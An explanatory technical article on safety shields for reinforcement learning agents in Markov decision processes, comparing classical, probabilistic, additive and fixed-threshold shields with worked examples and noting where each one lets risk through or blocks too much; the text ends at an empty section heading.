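# Safety shields for Markov decision processes under model uncertainty

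## What is a safety shield, and what must be known to build one?

A safety shield is a runtime component that blocks or replaces an agent's actions when a model of the environment shows them to be too risky. The safety guarantee depends on the model and a written safety specification. It holds for any policy the agent follows, whether the agent is a neural network, a hand-written controller or a random number generator. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) took the idea from earlier work on reactive systems (programs that respond continually to inputs) and applied it to agents that learn by trial and error.

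To build a shield, an engineer needs a model of how actions change the environment, at least in the respects that matter for safety, and an exact statement of what must not happen. The engineer doesn't need to know the agent's goal. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone. The model can omit temperature and the drone's destination, which may make it small enough to analyse even when the best delivery route is too hard to compute.

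### Markov decision processes and learning agents

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of actions available in each state and, for every state s and available action a, a probability distribution over next states. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives an example of a robot on a grid, where in one cell the action "east" moves the robot east with probability 0.6 and leaves it in place with probability 0.4. The distribution depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything in the past that affects the future.

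A policy is a rule for choosing an action, or a distribution over actions, based on the history so far. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy always gives a single action rather than a distribution. Once the policy is fixed, only chance affects what happens, so every event, such as reaching the goal or hitting a wall, has a definite probability.

Reinforcement learning is a way to find a good policy without knowing the transition probabilities. After each step the agent receives a numerical reward, and over many runs it adjusts its policy to raise the expected total, usually giving later rewards less weight. To learn what an action does, the agent has to try it, which can be dangerous. Designers can attach a large negative reward to accidents, but the agent then learns about accidents by having them. Könighofer and colleagues point out that even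 a trained agent that exploits what it has learned is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) includes a three-stage chain that is small enough to work through by hand. At stages 1 and 2, the agent picks one of two actions. "Careful" moves it to the next stage with certainty. "Risky" sends it to a bad state with probability 0.1 and to the next stage with probability 0.9. At stage 3 the agent has no choice, and the run ends in the bad state with probability 0.1 or finishes safely with probability 0.9. Presumably the risky action is faster or otherwise earns more reward, but the safety analysis can ignore reward.

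### Stating what must not happen

The simplest specification is a set of bad states that a run must never enter. Engineers write more complex requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a run unfolds. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). "Never enter a bad state" is written G ¬bad. A reach-avoid specification, which requires the agent to reach a goal without entering a hazard on the way, is written ¬hazard U goal.

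A reach-avoid specification combines a safety property, avoiding the hazard, with a liveness property, eventually reaching the target. A robot violates the safety property at the moment it enters the hazard. A robot that stands still forever violates the liveness property, but at no particular moment, because it could always set off later. Shields mostly deal with safety properties. Adding a deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property. For example, a robot that must reach the target within 30 minutes violates the specification at minute 30 if it has not arrived.

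Formally, a property is a safety property if every run that violates it starts with a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning after which the run violates the property however it continues. *RECREG* (2026) adds a condition, regularity, that makes such properties computable. A safety property is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly its bad prefixes. A finite automaton here is a machine with finitely many internal states that reads the run one step at a time and enters an accepting state as soon as what it has read is a bad prefix.

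Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank whose inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The sequence open, closed, open is a bad prefix, because the valve stayed closed for only one second and nothing later can undo the violation. An automaton for this rule needs only a handful of states, since it tracks just the current setting and how long it has lasted, up to three seconds.

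The automaton and the MDP then run together as a single model, called the product. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the MDP and q is a state of the automaton. An action moves s at random as before, and the automaton updates q by reading the labels of the new state. A pair is bad if q is accepting. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) uses this construction for temporal-logic formulas, building the automaton from the negation of the safety formula so that it accepts exactly the violations. In the product, breaking the specification is the same as reaching a bad state, so a single algorithm covers both.

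The number of states in the product can be as large as the number in the MDP multiplied by the number in the automaton, and the automaton grows quickly as the formula becomes more complicated. For the full logic, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the complexity of the analysis is polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For a plain "never enter these states" requirement, the complexity is only linear in the length of the formula.

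### The lowest and highest risk

Two numbers per state give most of the information a shield needs. V_min(s) is the smallest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from s, and V_max(s) is the largest. In the chain, we can compute both by working backwards. At stage 3, both equal 0.1. At stage 2, the careful action keeps the probability at 0.1, while the risky one raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so V_min is 0.1 and V_max is 0.19. From stage 1, taking the careful action twice gives V_min = 0.1, and taking the risky action twice gives V_max = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271. These two starting values are the figures that Heck and colleagues report.

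Working backwards is easy in a chain because no state ever recurs. Most models have loops, and there the values of different states depend on each other. They satisfy the equations

V_min(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_min(s′)

V_max(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_max(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′, bad states have value 1, and states from which no bad state is reachable have value 0. Value iteration solves them by repetition. Pranger (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a set of lecture slides, sets out the procedure: start with 1 for the bad states and 0 everywhere else, put the current values into the right-hand side, take the result as the new values, and stop when no value changes by more than a small tolerance. On the chain it finishes in three rounds.

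| Round | Lowest risk, stages 1 / 2 / 3 | Highest risk, stages 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 0 / 0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.19 / 0.19 / 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.271 / 0.19 / 0.1 |

In the intermediate rows, the values after n rounds are the lowest and highest risks within the next n steps. With a two-step horizon, the start of the chain looks perfectly safe for a careful agent because the unavoidable hazard is three steps ahead.

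The computation also yields policies that attain the two extremes, and for reaching or avoiding a set of states these can always be memoryless and deterministic. If V_max at the start is at most the safety threshold p, the largest violation probability allowed for a whole run, every policy is safe and no shield is needed. If V_min at the start exceeds p, no policy is safe and no shield can help. In the chain with p = 0.2, neither case applies. Two careful choices give a violation probability of 0.1, and one careful and one risky choice, in either order, give 0.19, but two risky choices give 0.271, which exceeds p.

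Value iteration approaches the true values from below, so stopping early understates the risk, which is a particular problem for safety. The remaining error can be large even when the values change little between rounds. For example, if a single state leads to a bad state with probability 0.001 and otherwise back to itself, the true risk is 1, because the accident eventually happens. With a tolerance of 0.01, value iteration stops after the first round and returns 0.001.

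*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm (a program that computes such probabilities), shows this effect in practice with a children's board game that has about 22,500 states. Loosening the precision setting from one in a million to 0.1 lowered the computed chance of winning from 0.631 to 0.582. Underestimating the chance of winning does little harm, but underestimating the chance of a collision can make a shield allow actions it should block.

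Sound variants of value iteration compute lower and upper bounds that converge on the true value, and a shield can use the upper bound. The other option is linear programming. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that linear programming takes polynomial time, whereas value iteration can need exponentially many iterations in the worst case but often outperforms general-purpose linear-programming solvers on common benchmarks.

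### The classical shield

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues is designed to keep the violation probability at exactly zero. It allows an action if and only if the agent can still avoid all bad states with certainty afterwards, which means that every next state the action can lead to must have V_min = 0.

Computing the shield requires only a list of which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. The construction treats the environment as an opponent in a game. It first marks the bad states as dangerous. Then it marks every state where each available action could lead to a state already marked, and it repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield permits exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all lie inside it. The running time is linear in the size of the graph.

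In the water-tank example, the tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the outflow is between 0 and 1. Combining the specification with this rough description of the tank gives a game of 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres because, under the three-second rule, opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100 if the inflow is at full rate and there is no outflow. The shield therefore acts several seconds before anything goes wrong, using a limit that did not have to be written into the specification.

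This shield is a benchmark for later ones because it is sound and fully permissive. It is sound because every policy meets the threshold of zero under it. Each permitted action leads to a state in the winning region, and each such state has at least one permitted action, so the run can continue forever without reaching a bad state. It is fully permissive because it never interferes with a policy that was already safe. If the shield blocks an action that a policy would take with positive probability, that action has a possible outcome from which no later behaviour can reduce the risk to zero, so the policy's violation probability was already above zero. Heck and colleagues restate the result as a theorem for MDPs with threshold zero.

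The proof works because a sum of nonnegative risks is zero only if every risk is zero. The shield can therefore evaluate each action separately, without information about what the agent did before or would have done if random outcomes had been different.

Alshiekh and colleagues' proof that the shield is "fully permissive" holds only relative to their rough model of the environment. For each blocked action, they show that some MDP consistent with the rough model makes a later violation possible, whatever the learner does. The real environment may be safer than that MDP, in which case the shield blocks a harmless action.

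### Why zero risk is often the wrong demand

In the three-stage chain, V_min is 0.1 at every stage, so no action lets the agent avoid the bad state with certainty. Read literally, the classical shield therefore allows no actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that one formally cannot compute a shield when no safe action exists, and that the practical solution is to weaken the requirement. Heck and colleagues extend the classical shield to such cases by permitting the actions that keep the risk at its minimum. In the chain, this shield permits only the careful action at both stages. It is sound for p = 0.2, but it blocks policies that take a single risky action, even though their violation probability of 0.19 is within the limit.

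Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, also argue that in real settings, policies that satisfy the zero-risk restriction may not exist. Sensors and actuators sometimes fail. A model that leaves out these failures is too optimistic, but if the game lets an opponent cause them at will, almost every state becomes dangerous. An algorithm that considers only which transitions are possible treats a gust of wind with probability 0.5 the same as one with probability 0.0001.

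Requiring zero risk can lower the reward an agent earns, even where a zero-risk route exists. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package between buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would displace it. A shield with a risk limit of zero over 20 steps forced the drone to take a long detour around the buildings and lowered its final reward. Shields with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. With either of these shields, the agent also learned faster than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

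Over an unlimited future, any hazard that recurs with some fixed probability will eventually occur, so V_min can be 1 even in a system that is acceptably safe for a day's work. Designers therefore often limit the number of steps to a horizon such as the mission time or the expected battery life, although this weakens the safety guarantee. Once they accept some risk, they also have to decide what to compare an action's risk with. Jansen and colleagues' δ-shield compares it with the risk of the safest action in the same state.

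### Offering a list or overruling a choice

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces any disallowed action with an allowed one. Alshiekh and colleagues called the two arrangements preemptive and post-posed. At stage 1 of the chain, a pre-shield that permits only the safest actions gives the agent the list {careful}. The corresponding post-shield lets the agent choose either action but always executes careful.

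In a finite model, a pre-shield can be a lookup table that lists the allowed actions in each state. Pranger gives one for a grid world with lava, with a limit of 0.05 on the lowest achievable risk of stepping onto lava within two steps. The table allows every direction in some cells but only north in five others, where going north still carries a risk of 0.0318. Because of that risk, a classical shield would allow no action in those five cells.

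A pre-shield requires an agent that can accept a changing list of options. A post-shield can work with a finished policy whose designer never planned for a shield, but it needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest letting the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one.

When the agent randomises, Heck and colleagues let the shield take the history and the whole distribution over actions as input. If the distribution is not acceptable, the shield removes the actions that are not among the safest and rescales the probabilities of the rest. For example, if three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield removes the first, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. If none of the agent's actions remain, the shield picks uniformly among the safest actions. Pre-shields and post-shields are nearly interchangeable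 in this setting. The choices that a post-shield leaves unchanged form the list of a pre-shield, and adding a replacement rule to a pre-shield gives a post-shield.

### Known chances and unknown ones

Everything so far assumes that the probabilities are known. Rolls of a fair die are random, but a player who knows the die is fair can compute the exact odds of any game played with it. If the die's bias is unknown, the odds themselves are uncertain. An MDP describes only the case where the probabilities are known.

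In the Storm tutorial's board game, an uncertainty of 1/36 in the probability of each die face affects the chance of winning more than the players' choices do. Players collect fruit from trees while a raven advances, and a six-sided die decides what happens each round. With every face at exactly 1/6, the best strategy wins with probability 0.631. Volk and colleagues then let each face have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, which makes the model an interval MDP, one with a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. The best achievable chance of winning is 0.432 if the true values are as unfavourable as the bounds permit, and 0.796 if they are as favourable as possible.

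Suppose that the unavoidable hazard at stage 3 of the chain is really 0.15, not 0.1. The lowest risk from the start is then also 0.15. A shield computed from the wrong figure would certify the careful policy for a threshold of 0.1, but the policy would exceed that threshold on average. Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct an error in the model.

The classical shield is partly immune to this error. It uses only the list of possible transitions, so changing a hazard from 0.1 to 0.15 doesn't affect its decisions. But it can allow unsafe actions if a transition is missing from the list. If the inflow to the water tank could reach 3 litres per second and the model omitted this, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could have taken in 9 litres and overflowed. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into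 the game by counting any behaviour outside the rough model as a win for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the model. Könighofer and colleagues say that a shield's guarantee is always relative to the model.

A shield that accepts some risk needs the actual probabilities, and in most applications they are estimated from data. If an engineer watches stage 3 a hundred times and counts ten failures, the natural estimate of the hazard is 0.1. But a true hazard of 0.15 would produce ten or fewer failures about 10% of the time, so the count alone cannot rule it out.

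## How does a shield judge actions when none is perfectly safe?

Suppose for now that an engineer knows the transition probabilities exactly. V_min gives the lowest risk of each state, but a shield has to judge actions. The usual measure of an action's risk is the lowest violation probability the agent can still achieve after taking it:

r(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_min(s′)

The sum weights the lowest risk of each next state by the probability of reaching it. For the safest action in s, r(s, a) equals V_min(s). At both stage 1 and stage 2 of the three-stage chain, the careful action has a risk of 0.1 and the risky action has a risk of 0.19.

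### Comparing each action with the safest one

The δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues allows action a in state s if

δ · r(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. For positive δ, an action may be up to 1/δ times as risky as the safest action in the same state. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. A larger δ therefore means a stricter shield. This is easy to get backwards, because the paper's introduction describes δ as the amount by which an action may raise the violation probability, whereas the formal definition uses a ratio.

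Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule because in some states every action carries a large risk, but one is still clearly better than the others. A fixed limit could block every action in such a state. The δ-shield always allows the safest action, because its risk is V_min(s), and multiplying that by δ, which is at most 1, cannot raise it above V_min(s).

The shield never blocks the safest actions in a state, so the safest policy remains available and V_min is the same in the shielded model as in the original. The risk r(s, a) assumes that the agent can make the safest choices later on. Because the shield leaves those choices available, the risks don't have to be recomputed after actions are blocked, and the shield can treat each state separately. It can also store the risks in a table and change δ during a run without new model checking. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ a little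 when the agent stops making progress towards its goal, then restoring it once progress resumes.

When δ = 0.5, the shield allows the risky action at both stages of the chain, because 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095, which is below 0.1. When δ = 0.6, the product is 0.114, so the shield blocks the risky action at both stages. The switch happens at δ = 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. No value of δ makes the shield allow exactly one risky action, which is what a safety threshold of p = 0.2 requires.

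For agents that randomise, Heck and colleagues apply the rule to the average risk of the distribution over actions, so an agent can take some actions that would fail the rule on their own. With δ = 0.6, an agent that picks the risky action with probability 0.7 and the careful one with probability 0.3 has an average risk of 0.163. This is below the limit of 0.1/0.6, about 0.167, so the shield leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

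### Where the ratio breaks down

If V_min(s) = 0, the rule becomes δ · r(s, a) ≤ 0. For any positive δ, only actions with zero risk satisfy it, so the shield blocks an action with a one-in-a-million risk even at δ = 0.001. Setting δ to 0 switches the shield off. In states that have a perfectly safe action, the multiplicative δ-shield is therefore the same as the classical shield, and adjusting δ has no useful effect.

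Heck and colleagues prove that the δ-shield can block harmless behaviour. In their counterexample, the agent chooses between an action with zero risk and one whose risk exactly equals the safety threshold. No policy can exceed the threshold, but the δ-shield still blocks the second action. The problem also appeared in their experiments on three grid worlds and a power-management task. In all four, the lowest possible risk at the start was zero, and the multiplicative shield allowed no risky choices whatever the value of δ.

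In dangerous states, the ratio is instead too permissive. If the lowest risk in a state is at least δ, the shield blocks nothing, not even an action that is certain to end in a bad state. With δ = 0.5 and a lowest risk of 0.5, an action with risk 1 still passes. The shield can also allow much smaller risks that exceed the threshold. Suppose the threshold p is 0.2, the safest action at the start has a risk of 0.2, and another has a risk of 0.28. The δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the second action, and no later choice can bring the run's violation probability back down to 0.2. Heck and colleagues construct a case of this kind for every δ and every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Only δ = 1 enforces every achievable threshold, and it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

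An additive variant limits the difference in risk. It allows an action if

r(s, a) ≤ V_min(s) + κ

where κ is a fixed allowance, and here a larger number means a looser shield. In a state with a perfectly safe action, this rule also allows actions with a risk of up to κ. In the chain it allows the risky action at both stages if κ is at least 0.09, and at neither stage otherwise.

The additive variant was hard to tune. In many of the models that Heck and colleagues tested, it behaved either like the classical shield or as if there were no shield. On the power-management task, an agent that ignored safety had a violation probability of 0.479. At safety thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, the additive shield allowed every choice and left that probability unchanged. In a small corridor with slippery cells, it cut a randomly acting agent's violation probability from 0.733 to zero, but allowed only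 11.6% of the agent's choices, the same share as the classical shield.

A shield can also use a ratio of the chances of staying safe. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that adapts the definitions of Jansen and colleagues, requires an action's best chance of avoiding the bad states to be at least λ times the best chance available in that state. Setting λ to 0 or 1 has the same effect as setting δ to 0 or 1, but the values in between have different effects. If the lowest risk is 0.1, the best chance of staying safe is 0.9, so λ = 0.5 allows any action with a chance of at least 0.45, which is a risk of up to 0.55. The δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows risks only up to 0.2.

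### A fixed limit and a fallback

A θ-shield allows an action if r(s, a) is at most a fixed threshold θ, whatever the alternatives are. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, developed an early version independently of Jansen and colleagues. Their simulated car has to turn left at a junction without traffic lights while avoiding another car and a pedestrian. In each state it can brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate. The shield allows an action if the car can still satisfy the specification afterwards with a probability above a chosen level. They give 0.99 as an example for avoiding collisions, which corresponds to θ = 0.01.

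A fixed limit is easier to interpret than a ratio, but it can leave the agent with no action. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rule this out in their theory by assuming that every state has an action within the limit. This assumption is strong because r(s, a) is an average over next states. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.5 to a state whose lowest risk is 0.3, and otherwise to a state with no risk. The action's risk is 0.15, so a θ-shield with θ = 0.2 allows it, but half the time the agent lands in a state where every action exceeds the limit.

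Practical shields therefore need a fallback for when no action meets the safety threshold. Bouton and colleagues have the car take the safest action, and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) achieves the same by switching to a relative rule with δ = 1. Könighofer and colleagues also mention a predefined manoeuvre such as braking or landing. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues use the additive rule as the fallback. If no action meets the threshold θ, the shield allows every action whose risk is within κ of the safest, so setting κ = 0 leaves only the safest actions. Their experiments used θ = 0.2 for three small benchmarks and θ = 0.01 for a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, with κ between 0.01 and 0.05.

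If κ is too large, a stricter θ can loosen the shield. In the chain with κ = 0.1, θ = 0.15 allows only the careful action. Lowering θ to 0.05 rules out both actions and triggers the fallback, which allows the risky action because its risk is only 0.09 above the minimum.

The rules differ most in very safe or very dangerous states. The table gives the highest action risk each rule allows, with κ = 0.05 for both the additive rule and the fallback.

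| Lowest risk in the state | δ-shield, δ = 0.5 | Additive rule | θ-shield, θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.35 (fallback) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 (fallback) |

### How allowed risks add up

Setting θ equal to the safety threshold p doesn't enforce the threshold. In the chain with θ = p = 0.2, the risky action has a risk of 0.19 at stage 1 and, if the agent survives, 0.19 again at stage 2, so the shield allows it both times. An agent that takes it at both stages has a violation probability of 0.271, the highest possible in the chain. The δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the same two choices.

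Both checks use correct numbers, but each leaves something out. At stage 1, the figure of 0.19 is based on the assumption that the agent will be careful at stage 2, which the shield does not ensure. At stage 2, the figure of 0.19 includes only future risk and excludes the 0.1 chance of failure that the agent has already accepted. A shield that limits the total risk of a run must count the risk taken at both stages.

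A shield that checks only future risk can let an agent exceed the allowed probability of a violation, and the excess grows with the length of the run. Könighofer and colleagues describe a four-step example in which action A is harmless and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification allows a violation probability of 0.1 over the four steps, so a policy may take B at most once. The shield allows B every time because the agent could always choose A afterwards. As Könighofer and colleagues point out, the agent can therefore take B at every step and break the specification. Its violation probability is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. Even with a limit of 0.01, an agent that takes a 1% risk at each of 100 steps fails with a probability of about 0.63.

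Limiting risk over a finite horizon does not limit the risk of a whole run to the same value, because the horizon moves forward with the agent. If the limit is 0.05 over the next 20 steps, the shield applies it afresh at every step, so the total risk over a 200-step run can exceed 0.05.

This weakens the claim by Bouton and colleagues that the trained policy is guaranteed to satisfy the specification at the level the user chose. In the chain, a required success probability of 0.8 lets the agent take both risky actions, but its actual success probability is then 0.729. The term "θ-safe" can also mislead. Galesloot and colleagues call a policy θ-safe if it uses only actions that pass the θ check, so the policy with two risky actions is 0.2-safe even though its violation probability is 0.271. They say that they disregard past risk to keep the computation tractable, and Brorholt and colleagues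 give the same reason.

There is also an argument for ignoring past risk, since an agent that has survived a risky action is in no more danger than one that reached the same state carefully. Könighofer and colleagues argue that policies that track past risk tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they block actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped. They prefer a shield that allows any action after which the specification can still be met from the current state. This is reasonable if the designer cares about the danger at each moment. But a designer who has promised that at most 20% of runs will fail must also count the runs that failed earlier, which account for the missing 0.1 in the chain.

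### Assuming the worst about later choices

Jansen and colleagues also discuss a stricter rule, which assumes the agent will make the most dangerous choices later. It replaces V_min with V_max in the formula for an action's risk and compares the result with a fixed limit. In the chain, this assumption changes the actions' risks only at stage 1, since the agent has no choices left after stage 2.

| Stage and assumption | Careful | Risky |
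|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, safest later choices | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Stage 1, worst later choices | 0.19 | 0.271 |
| Stage 2, either assumption | 0.1 | 0.19 |

With a limit of 0.2, this shield allows only the careful action at stage 1 and both actions at stage 2. Every policy it allows has a violation probability of at most 0.19, which is within the limit. In general, if the agent's first action passes the check, the violation probability of the whole run is within the limit, because the check covers everything the agent could do afterwards. However, the shield also blocks the policy that takes the risky action first and the careful action second, even though its violation probability is also 0.19.

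With a limit of 0.15, the shield blocks every action at stage 1, because even the careful action has a worst-case risk of 0.19. Yet two careful actions would give a violation probability of only 0.1. The worst case of 0.19 occurs when the agent takes the risky action at stage 2, which the same shield would block.

Jansen and colleagues warn that the stricter rule can restrict the agent too much or leave it with no allowed action. This is more likely in larger models, where a reckless agent has many chances to fail. In the larger of two drone-delivery benchmarks that Heck and colleagues used, an agent choosing uniformly at random reaches a bad state with probability close to 1. Every action available at the start must then have a worst-case risk close to 1, so the stricter rule would block all of them at any useful limit, even though the drone has a policy with no risk.

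## How can a shield be computed when the full model is too large?

Könighofer and colleagues note that the time needed to compute risks over a finite horizon is linear in the number of states, actions and steps. The difficulty is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents and variables. On a map with 100 positions, one robot has 100 possible states, two robots have 10,000 and five have 10 billion. Each yes-or-no fact in the model, such as whether a parcel is still on its shelf, doubles the count.

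Jansen and colleagues faced both kinds of growth in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The full MDP for a classic maze has about 10⁵⁰ states. They combined several reductions to make a shield computable. Some keep the computed risks exact, while others can make a dangerous action look safe.

### Dropping the rewards

In Pac-Man, the player earns points for each dot, so a model for maximising the score has to record which dots are left, and n dots give 2ⁿ possibilities. The danger of being caught depends only on where Pac-Man and the ghosts are. The safety-relevant model therefore keeps each agent's position and whose turn it is, and drops the dots. This reduces the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². The reduction factor, 10³⁸, is roughly 2¹²⁶, the number of possibilities for 126 dots.

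Dropping a detail from the model introduces no error if that detail doesn't affect how the remaining ones change. If the ghosts sped up as the dots ran out, the model would have to keep the number of dots. In this version of the game, eating the last dot ends the round, but the safety-relevant model omits that, so it can count collisions that would only happen after the round is over. This overstates the risk when few dots are left and may lead the shield to block a winning move, but it never makes an action look safer than it is.

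A model with 10¹² states is still too large to solve in one piece. Storing one 8-byte number per state would take 8 terabytes, and Jansen and colleagues used a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Learning how the other agents move

The safety-relevant model needs probabilities for the ghosts' moves. Jansen and colleagues estimate them by watching each ghost in small mazes and counting what it does. Counting separately for every pair of positions would take a lot of data, so they divide the maze into zones as seen from the ghost, such as "near and to the north". Let h(v, v′, c) be the number of times the ghost moved from position v to position v′ while Pac-Man was in zone c. The estimated probability of that move is

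B(v, c)(v′) = h(v, v′, c) / Σ h(v, w, c)

where the sum runs over all positions w that the ghost can move to from v. Suppose that a ghost at a junction, with Pac-Man near and to the north, went north 70 times, east 20 times and west 10 times. The model then gives these moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Because the zones are relative to the ghost, the same behaviour model also works in larger mazes.

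This step makes stronger assumptions about the world than any of the others. It assumes that a ghost behaves the same way wherever Pac-Man is within a zone. Suppose a ghost gives chase with probability 0.9 from one cell away and 0.5 from four cells away, and both distances count as "near". If the data contain the two cases equally often, the model uses 0.7 for both, which is too low when the ghost is one cell away and the danger is greatest. A move that never occurred in the data gets probability zero, so the shield treats it as impossible. Jansen and colleagues mention the softmax function as another way to turn counts into probabilities, which would give every move a positive probability. The model also assumes that each ghost's behaviour depends only on its own position and Pac-Man's zone, so it cannot represent ghosts that hunt together.

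### Looking only at the near future

Jansen and colleagues limit the horizon to 10 steps, partly to reduce the model's size. They also do so because the lowest risk over an unlimited future is often 1, and because errors in the learned behaviour accumulate with every step. However, the risk over ten steps can understate the risk over a longer period, but never overstate it. For example, a turn into a dead end looks safe if the ghost needs eleven steps to arrive.

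A short horizon also lets the computation proceed one state at a time. For each state in which Pac-Man has to decide, the model checker builds a small MDP of everything reachable within the horizon, finds the risk of each action and discards the model. This gives the same results as a single large computation with the same horizon, because the δ-shield never blocks the safest action and so never changes V_min. Memory use stays low, and different processors can handle different states. However, this method repeats work, because neighbouring states share most of their possible futures.

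These small models can leave out distant ghosts. If every agent moves one cell per step, a ghost more than 20 cells away cannot meet Pac-Man within 10 steps, so leaving it out doesn't change the 10-step risk.

The last way to reduce the computation is to compute the shield only for critical states. In a second case study, a forklift collects packages in a warehouse where other forklifts are working, and the crowded area around the exit is the most dangerous. Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings nearest the exit. Shielding eight crossings raised the share of successful training runs from 0.16 to 0.71, and shielding more had little further effect. But the forklift is unrestricted at the other crossings, so it can drive towards a shielded crossing where every option will already be dangerous when it arrives.

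### Combining risks from separate ghosts

Even within ten steps, four ghosts make the small models large, because the numbers of possible positions multiply. Jansen and colleagues therefore compute the risk from each ghost as if it were the only one. They then combine the results using the inclusion-exclusion principle, on the grounds that being caught by one ghost is statistically independent of being caught by another. For two ghosts with separate risks r₁ and r₂, the combined risk is

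r₁ + r₂ − r₁ · r₂

Separate risks of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.28.

This formula is correct for a route fixed in advance if the ghosts move independently. But the shield's r₁ and r₂ are each the minimum risk over everything Pac-Man could do later, and the two minimums may require different choices.

Suppose an action takes Pac-Man into a corridor where it must then go left or right. One ghost is certain to catch it on the left, and another on the right. Pac-Man can escape either ghost alone by going the other way, so r₁ = r₂ = 0. The combined risk is therefore 0, but the true risk is 1. A θ-shield, a δ-shield and even a classical shield would all allow the action if they used the combined risk.

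In the model of Jansen and colleagues, the combined figure is never too high, so any error makes the shield less safe. Let u₁ and u₂ be the best chances of escaping each ghost alone, and let U be the best chance of escaping both. We can show that U never exceeds u₁ · u₂ by working backwards from the horizon, where they are equal. When a ghost moves, averaging over its moves affects only that ghost's factor in the product, so the inequality still holds. It also holds when Pac-Man moves, because U must be based on one action, whereas u₁ and u₂ can each be based on a different one. The true lowest risk is therefore never below the combined figure.

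The argument requires Pac-Man's own moves to be certain. On a slippery floor, the formula can also overstate the risk. If a slip with probability 0.1 sends Pac-Man into both ghosts at once, the formula gives a risk of 0.19, but the true risk is 0.1.

A cautious way to keep the models small is to fix one route for the agent, compute the risk from each ghost along that route, and add up the risks. The sum is never below the true lowest risk, because the route is only one of the agent's options and the sum counts double collisions twice. In the corridor, the sum is 1 for either direction. However, a badly chosen route makes the shield stricter than necessary.

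In the experiments with three and four ghosts, the ghosts often encircled Pac-Man despite the shield. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the ten-step horizon. But separate calculations also miss the danger of encirclement, and the experiments don't show whether the horizon or the separate calculations mattered more.

### How long the construction took

Jansen and colleagues published these construction times in 2020. They used the model checker Storm, and the times are for a single processor.

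| Maze size | Ghosts | Model-checking calls | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 |

Jansen and colleagues say that many of the separate models had roughly a million states. The average time per call stayed between 0.07 and 0.18 seconds, so the total time grew mainly because larger mazes need more calls. The largest maze took about five and a half hours. Since the calls are independent, running them in parallel on the same computer's four cores could have reduced this to under an hour and a half.

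Könighofer and colleagues write that by 2025 the best shielding methods could handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

### Computing risks while the agent is moving

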